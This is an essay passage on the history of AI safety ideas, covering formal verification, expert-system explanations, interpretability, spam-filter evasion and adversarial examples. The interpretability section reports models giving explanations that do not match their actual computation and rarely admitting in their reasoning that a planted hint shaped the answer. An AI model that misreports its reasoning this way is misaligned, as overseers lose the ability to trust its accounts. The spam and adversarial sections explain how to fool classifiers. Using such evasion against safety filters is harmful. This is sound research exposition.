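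The proposal also attracted public money. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where David Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check other AI systems' proposed actions, and to demonstrate it on bounded problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

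One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound drops to 37%. The result therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how often the model is wrong. Such estimates are least reliable in new situations, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create many of them.

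They also argue that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan only requires predictions about the things it depends on, whereas a guarantee has to cover every harmful side effect. People might also be unable to inspect the AI system's own model.

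Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who reads that a proof assumes dry roads knows not to rely on it in the rain. This is a reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring safety for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. If the set includes a pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may have to drive very slowly near a pavement to guarantee safety. Leaving this out of the set means the guarantee fails when somebody does it. Any choice between these extremes is a judgement about acceptable risk, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set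 the risk limits.

Harm may be even harder to specify than the world. A company that wanted to prove its chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model in its specification, because whether advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, job or family. The company could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes is harmful, but it would then have to determine what a neural network believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

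Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge all three difficulties but reply that a specification can often use a simpler property in place of harm. In medical research, for example, it could limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be to people. Another option is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network learn what the difficult words mean. This makes the specification easier to write, but the proof then depends on whether the network has learned the right meaning, which is much the same problem the proof was meant to solve.

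These replies work well for systems with a bounded task. An insulin pump can do harm in a limited number of ways, and doctors already measure them. The replies work much less well for a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this, and say that specifications get harder to write for systems that operate in more open-ended settings, though these are also the systems that worry them most.

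### Software proofs written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that progress in AI could make proofs much easier to produce, and for software this has happened. Software suits verification because it runs on a processor, whose instructions have exact definitions. Until recently, the main obstacle was the amount of human labour required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

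Language models now write such proofs, and their mistakes matter little because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*. Progress has been quick. In late 2025 the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported that off-the-shelf models succeeded on only 27% of a set of verified-programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs.

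Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had earlier created Z3, a solver that Microsoft used to catch thousands of software defects. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because a small edit to the code could break them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proof guided by a person.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a much larger result. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote 180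 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test shows only that a program didn't crash on the inputs someone tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

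This is a strong result, but the libraries may still have bugs. The proofs cover only how the test programs use them. They also assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified model of the Linux operating system, and programs that do one thing at a time. Most importantly, a library can avoid crashing and still give the wrong answer. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could still pass. The proof of seL4 covered what the system should do as well as how it might fail, so it established much more about a single piece of software.

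The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a news report in Ukrainian, mentions an image decoder that failed only on an input of almost 64 megabytes, while using more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzing is unlikely to find such a case by chance. Claude fixed bugs it found and then wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

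A later Anthropic experiment shows how much depends on having a specification. The researchers collected 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow, and asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives these results for the two most successful methods:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found when told the rule |
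|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |

The informal proofs were ordinary reasoning, which no program checked. The model found nearly every mistake when given the rule for what the software was supposed to do, and missed about half or more without it.

Models are getting better at working out the rules that code should follow. When reviewing code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models could recall some of the older bugs, which may explain part of the gain. But of the nine bugs unfamiliar to every model, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none. This suggests that AI could help write software specifications, since code and its documentation contain many clues about what the programmers wanted, but there is no comparable record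 of everything that people would count as harm.

Some supporters of the guaranteed safe AI proposal now work on verifying ordinary software. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that Barrett co-founded a company, &Truth, to do this with AI and Lean. Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal with Barrett, has presented a project that uses Lean to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library. Cryptography is a good place to start, because mathematicians have already defined exactly what such a library should compute.

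## Did the explanations of expert systems shape interpretability research?

Interpretability research tries to make a model's workings understandable to people. It may reveal problems that nobody had thought of, whereas formal verification can only check rules that someone has thought to write down. Work in the 1970s on expert systems that could explain their conclusions influenced later research on explainable AI, partly because some of the same people worked on both. The expert systems work doesn't seem to have influenced mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers the internals of neural networks.

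### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the antibiotic adviser that never reached the wards, let a doctor type WHY when it asked a question and HOW about any fact or goal it had mentioned. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital:

1. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It already knows that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, rule 37 points strongly to the Enterobacteriaceae.
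2. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN replies that it needs the category to identify the organism, and displays rule 3, which makes this connection.
3. The doctor asks HOW it knows that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN replies that rule 27 supported this with a certainty of 0.8, and the alternative, growth only without oxygen, with 0.2.
4. The doctor asks HOW it knows the result of the stain. MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

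MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" of the consultation. For each goal, the tree recorded which questions MYCIN had asked, which rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, the program looked for rules that could have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them.

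Translating the rules into English was fairly easy because the developers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a fill-in-the-blank sentence template. The explanations matched what the program had done because they came directly from the record of its reasoning.

### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, found that stating the rules was not enough when he tried to teach medical students with them through a program called GUIDON. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this, so it could state the rule but couldn't justify it.

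MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. Some conditions in the rules weren't medical evidence. One rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, which kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. A student reading the rule could easily mistake the age check for a fact about the disease.

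The people who wrote MYCIN's rules had left out the reasons because the program worked without them. The steps from tetracycline to stained teeth are the same for every child, so a program doesn't need to go through them each time. The experts often couldn't explain why a rule was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously followed. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions that a rule could carry a written justification, but MYCIN couldn't reason about that text.

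Clancey also noticed that an explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose, an account that biologists had discredited. Clancey thought a better explanation connects a rule to a process that the student already understands. He wrote a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. For example, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

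Years later, Clancey recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He had come to think it was more accurate to call them the developers' representations of what three doctors knew.

### Swartout's remedy

William Swartout tried to preserve the reasons missing from expert systems by recording them while a program was being written. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too large.

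In XPLAIN, a person writes down two kinds of knowledge, and an "automatic programmer" combines them:

1. The domain model contains medical facts. Digitalis makes parts of the heart more likely to take over the setting of its rhythm, which can cause a fatal disturbance. Low potassium and high calcium have the same effect.
2. The domain principles describe what to do. One principle is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers.
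3. The automatic programmer searches the model for conditions that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes code to check for each and reduce the dose.
4. It saves a record of how each piece of code followed from the facts and the principle.

When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, the doctor can ask why. XPLAIN uses the saved record to explain that the program lowers the dose if potassium is low, because low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The older version could only explain that it was checking for sensitivities as a step towards starting therapy.

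Swartout's approach answers Clancey's criticism, and he cites Clancey's earlier work. But somebody has to know the reasons and write them down in a form that the automatic programmer can use. Swartout reimplemented major portions of the digitalis adviser this way, showing that the approach was possible for one well-understood drug. It would be much harder in a field where experts can't justify their own rules. It doesn't help with a model that learns its patterns from data, because there are no designer's reasons to record.

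### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

A study of pneumonia in the 1990s showed how dangerous a learned pattern without a reason could be. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The team used eight methods to train models on 9,847 of the records and tested the models on the other 4,352. The team included Bruce Buchanan, who had helped develop MYCIN, and Rich Caruana, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University.

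The researchers had each model choose the patients most likely to survive and counted how many of those patients had died. When each model chose about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those it chose had died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether they chose 10% of the patients or 60%. None was significantly better or worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings to estimate the odds of an outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting a difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average.

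One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. For example, it might predict a low risk if the patient was under 23 and had enough oxygen in the blood. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, varied how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk":

| How many times worse | Patients judged low risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
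|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 of 4,305 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 of 2,926 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 of 1,521 (1.0%) | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 of 287 (0.3%) | 16.9% |

Overall accuracy was the wrong measure, as in fraud detection. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients judged low risk, so the third model suited them best, although it was wrong about more than half of all patients.

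Caruana (2017) recounts in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that one learned rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die. A model trained on these outcomes will correctly predict that patients with asthma are less likely to die. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, these patients will lose the intensive care that protected them, and at least 20% may die.

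Caruana thought that a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected the network for asthma, but it might have learned other harmful patterns that the rules had not revealed. He writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team did not use the network, despite its accuracy on test data, and used logistic regression instead.

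### How much accuracy did the team give up?

The model rejected for safety seems to have had only a small advantage on these 14,199 patients, although writers often describe it as far better. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap between the network and logistic regression was only about 0.02 on this dataset, whereas on a different one the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A small gap is consistent with the near-tie in the 1997 comparison.

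Other evidence suggests that neural networks did better on some pneumonia data. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005) compared 11 models on 686 patients, and a special kind of neural network performed best. The researchers may therefore have given up a lot of accuracy in one setting and very little in another.

The papers from 1995 and 1997 don't mention the asthma rule or the decision not to use the network, so the story comes from Caruana's later accounts. He worked on the project and found the pattern again when he returned to the data, so there is little reason to doubt him. But the team had other reasons to prefer a simple model. They hoped for one that a doctor could work out on paper, and the neural network had about 600 weights, while one of the competing models had only ten parameters.

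The researchers also knew about the general danger without the rules. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a clear case where this assumption fails. The rule was valuable because it identified a specific group of patients who could be harmed.

### Additive models

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with generalised additive models, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani had developed in the 1980s. If p is the probability of death, such a model has the form:

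log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke explain in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) that the curves make the model more accurate than a linear one, but people can still understand it because each fact contributes separately. The 2015 version also included some terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, and a person can read each of these terms as a coloured grid.

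On the pneumonia data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.84, the additive model 0.85, and the additive model with pairwise terms 0.86. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to understand, both scored 0.85. The differences are small, but people could inspect a model without losing accuracy.

The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Its risk curve for age had a small jump at 67, which might reflect the effects of retirement, and showed a lower risk at 105 than at 95.

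A doctor can correct such a model by redrawing a curve. Suppose a patient's total is −1.9, including −0.3 for asthma, which gives a predicted 13% chance of death. If the doctor changes the asthma term to +0.3, the total becomes −1.3 and the predicted risk rises to 21%. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training, because related findings such as wheezing could absorb part of its effect and make the problem harder to see. It is safer to train the model with asthma included and correct the term afterwards.

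Whether the term needs correcting depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that the original model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care. A hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs a different prediction.

Additive models don't solve Clancey's problem. The curve shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but not that intensive care is the reason. Doctors had to supply that reason from their own knowledge, just as a teacher has to explain the rule about tetracycline. Doctors could miss a harmful pattern that looked plausible, or "correct" a surprising one that was true.

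The link to expert systems here is more than a resemblance. Buchanan co-wrote both pneumonia studies from the 1990s, and the rule-learning program rated its rules with a certainty factor, a term also used in MYCIN. The 2015 paper cites this work. But although the readable rule that exposed the problem came from expert systems, the additive models came from statistics.

### DARPA's programme and Rudin's objection

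The phrase "explainable AI" dates from 2004, when Michael van Lent and colleagues used it to describe a military training game whose simulated soldiers could explain their actions. Van Lent worked at a research institute at the University of Southern California where Swartout was director of technology.

DARPA made the term "explainable AI" popular with its programme of that name, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams. Some teams built models that were easier to understand, and others wrote programs to explain the decisions of existing neural networks, for example by highlighting the part of an image that had most affected the result. The programme's managers cited the early work on MYCIN and Swartout's later research. Clancey co-wrote a long review of research on explanation for the programme, published in 2019. This is good evidence that ideas from expert systems reached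 explainable AI, although the methods for explaining neural networks were mostly new.

When the programme ended, its managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only under some conditions. For instance, the task had to be hard enough for the AI's help to matter.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this research was misguided. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, we could use the explanation instead of the model. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

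Rudin also denied that understandable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful variables. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest in three cases:

- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

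On data from a county in Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

A few months earlier, the philosopher Alex John London had defended the opposite priority, arguing that careful tests of a medical system's accuracy matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This is a good argument when the tests resemble the intended use, but the pneumonia network's test did not, because every patient in it had received hospital care.

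Another objection is that seeing inside a model may not help people. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information. But the participants were not property experts, whereas the readers of the pneumonia rules were doctors.

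The pneumonia results mostly support Rudin, since eight very different methods were almost equally accurate. Her argument is harder to apply to images and language, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. Nobody has built a short list of rules that can write an essay or a program as well as a large language model.

### What mechanistic interpretability drew on

Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand such networks after training. Chris Olah and colleagues set out much of the approach in *Zoom In* (2020). They argued that networks contain understandable "features", such as detectors for curves, and that the connections between these features form "circuits". In one image classifier, they found a car detector that combined detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A second founding paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues,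 2021), applied the approach to small language models.

Neither paper cites MYCIN, Clancey or Swartout. *Zoom In* builds on earlier research that visualised what the units in a neural network respond to, and compares interpretability research to biology after the invention of the microscope. The 2021 paper compares its task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Expert systems would have been an odd model for either paper, because their designers wrote the rules and already knew what they meant.

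Earlier work had connected the two fields. In 1988 Stephen Gallant described neural networks that worked as expert systems and produced if-then rules to justify their conclusions. Other researchers spent much of the 1990s trying to extract rules from trained networks. Olah and colleagues may have heard of this work, but there is no sign that they used it.

Mechanistic interpretability does have one well-documented source in older AI. To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers often run the network on one input, save an internal value, and insert it into a run on a different input. If the output changes to match the first input, that part probably carries the relevant information. Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) based an early version of this method on causal mediation analysis and cited Judea Pearl's work on direct and indirect effects. Pearl had developed his theory of causation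 from his research on Bayesian networks. The citation is much better evidence of influence than any resemblance to MYCIN.

### When stated reasons don't match the computation

A language model can explain itself in fluent English, but the explanation may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and traced how the substitute's features affected one another.

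The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits both. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

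The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. Their evidence is limited because the substitute may not work exactly like the original model, and the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One sum also can't show how common such mismatches are.

In another Anthropic study from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured this differently, by slipping hints into questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

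This is almost the reverse of the problem Clancey found. MYCIN accurately reported which rules it had used but couldn't justify them. Claude gave a good justification for its answer, but the justification described a method the model had apparently not used. The mismatch is closer to Clancey's observation about the experts, who followed their rules easily but had to construct a justification when he asked for one. It also resembles a problem Swartout saw in programs that displayed prewritten explanations. A programmer could change the code without changing the explanation, so nothing kept the two consistent.

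These similarities probably arose because researchers rediscovered the same problem. It can occur whenever one process makes a decision and another explains it, and people have it too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people confidently gave the wrong reasons for their own behaviour. Researchers could therefore have come to doubt a language model's explanations without reading about expert systems.

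Swartout's remedy doesn't transfer to neural networks either. He could save the reasons for each step because a person had written them down before the program existed. Developers can save every change to a neural network's weights during training, but that record contains no reasons, so people still have to work out what the changes mean.

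## Did fraud and spam filtering shape research on attacks and changing data?

Deep learning researchers also rediscovered a weakness of older spam filters: an opponent who knows how a model works can usually fool it. Spam researchers had a mathematical theory of such attacks by 2004, but the researchers who found in 2013 that deep networks are easy to fool did not build on it. AI safety researchers did borrow a standard method for data that change over time, but they took it from statistics rather than from spam or fraud filtering.

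### How a spammer beats a word-weight filter

Many early spam filters used simple Bayes, the method behind the Leeds program for abdominal pain. Such a filter gives each word a weight:

weight = log₂(how often the word appears in spam ÷ how often it appears in legitimate mail)

Suppose "cheap" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "offer" is four times as common, "meeting" is a quarter as common and "Thursday" is half as common. Their weights are +3, +2, −2 and −1. The filter adds up the weights and blocks any message with a total of 3 or more.

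| Message | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cheap offer | 5 | Blocked |
| cheap offer meeting | 3 | Blocked |
| cheap offer meeting Thursday | 2 | Delivered |

Adding the word "meeting" to a spam message can help it get past the filter, and the reader still sees the offer. The filter's weights were right for the mail it learned from, because people who wrote "meeting" were usually arranging one. They stop being right once spammers learn that adding the word helps.

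Spammers adapted to each new defence. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that spammers began putting their text in images in 2005. Developers responded with programs that recognised known spam images and read the text in new ones. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, which made them look like the puzzles that websites use to keep out spam programs.

Mail also changes when nobody is trying to fool a filter. A company may start selling abroad and receive orders written in a different style. Fraud detectors have to deal with both deliberate evasion and ordinary change, which is partly why Falcon tracked its own performance.

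### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. It has three moves:

1. The filter learns its weights from ordinary mail, as if it had no opponent.
2. The spammer, who knows the weights, finds the cheapest set of changes that would get each blocked message delivered. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth.
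3. The filter's designer, who knows how the spammer chooses, changes the filter to allow for it.

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added to it, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter gained a point for each correct decision and lost one for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an advertisement.

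Finding the cheapest changes is an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, like the problem of choosing ships, since the spammer either makes a change or doesn't. The designer's reply uses this calculation in reverse. For each incoming message, the new filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

P(message | spam, after changes) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would send as this message

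In the example, "cheap offer meeting Thursday" is suspicious because it scores just under the limit, and removing either innocent word would put it back over. A spammer trying to add as few words as possible would send this message. A real message about a meeting would usually score much lower, and a spammer would have no reason to add enough innocent words to match that score.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message cost 10 points:

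| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words at a fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Added words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Added words made the ordinary filter useless, while the new filter did about as well as if there had been no attack. The new filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the test with synonyms. The ordinary filter blocked two. The new filter could be more lenient towards unaltered messages because a spammer would rarely send a message that the ordinary filter would block.

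These results are close to a best case, because the simulated spammers followed exactly the strategy the new filter was designed to counter, and each side knew the other's costs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn about it.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game with added words for many rounds, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. Once spammers used a word heavily, the filter stopped counting it as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped it. The word then became a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammers went back to it.

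### Tiny changes to images

Deep networks turned out to have a similar weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded with every network they studied. For example, a well-known image classifier labelled a series of photographs as ostriches after changes that people could hardly see.

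Random changes did far less harm than changes designed to fool a network. When the researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right after much smaller designed changes. Some of the designed changes also worked on other networks. When the researchers enlarged changes designed for one network, a second network trained on entirely different images got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

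Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misleading images might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the fractions among all the numbers on a line. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation, which is that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a model adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by

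784 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 3.9

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.14. If this explanation is right, the network fails for much the same reason as the spam filter. Many small contributions, all chosen to move the score in the same direction, add up to a large change. The explanation is probably incomplete, since it accounted for many but not all of the mistakes that different networks shared.

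The most influential defence was to train networks on altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for any change to the image within a fixed limit. L measures how wrong the network is. The inner part finds the change to each image that raises L the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting L.

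An ordinary network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack. A network trained in the new way got 98.8% right without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack the researchers tried. On small colour photographs, their best network got 87.3% right without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest one. These results cover only particular attacks, so they give less assurance than a verifier's proof of robustness.

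### Did the history begin in 2004 or 2014?

By 2017, many papers dated the start of research on such attacks to a 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli argued that this was a decade too late. Dalvi and colleagues had published on the subject in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning was suitable for jobs where it would have opponents. NIPS, a leading conference for neural network research, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007.

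The older field had also reached neural networks independently. Before 2010, its researchers knew that filters based on weighted sums were easy to fool, and they had begun spreading the weight more evenly across many words so that a spammer would have to change more of them. Some hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the strongest attack they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files.

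But that attack was better suited to simple models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used the slope of a model's score to find the most effective changes. They easily fooled nonlinear detectors, including neural networks. They also altered pictures of handwritten digits, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper.

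Biggio and Roli had an interest in the dispute, because an earlier starting date gives their own group more credit, but the dates they give are correct and easy to check. They also accept that the two discoveries were parallel. Their group wanted to know how criminals could get past a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks had learned and expected the changes to be visible.

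The early papers' references support this account:

- Szegedy and colleagues list 13 works, none of them about spam or security. They compare their method to a technique from object detection.
- *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* doesn't cite the spam research either.
- *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot and colleagues, 2015) cites Barreno, Biggio and others, and points out that Biggio's framework for securing classifiers had not considered deep networks. Several of its authors worked in computer security.
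- Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on minimising the worst case in 1945. Their only link to the spam research is a thesis by one of Lowd's students, which they cite in passing.

The formula of Mądry and colleagues closely resembles the game of Dalvi and colleagues because in both, a designer prepares for an opponent's best move. But the references suggest that the resemblance comes from a shared background in game theory and statistics rather than from borrowing. The security researchers did bring the older work into deep learning from about 2015, after the main discovery.

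Knowing the older work didn't always help. Papernot and colleagues also proposed a defence called distillation, which later failed against attacks developed on a substitute model. Biggio and colleagues had already shown in 2013 that such attacks could carry over to the target model. The spam literature would also have been an unreliable guide for someone starting in early 2013, when some spam researchers still hoped that nonlinear models were safe.

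### Data that drift

Dalvi and colleagues warned that methods for data that changes over time can't deal with a spammer, because they don't allow for changes that depend on the filter. Drift without an opponent is easier to handle. One approach is to detect when a filter is getting worse and retrain it. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes a group of classifiers for spam blogs that could do this without new hand-labelled examples.

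Statisticians had a more exact approach for one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same:

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

Here x is the input and y the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learns from daytime images and is then used at night. The images (x) are darker, but the right answer (y) for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

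The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 how to correct for covariate shift by importance weighting. Each old example gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) ÷ p_train(x)

Suppose a company tests a spam filter on 1,000 messages, 800 personal and 200 business. In use, 20% of messages will be personal and 80% business.

| | Personal | Business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
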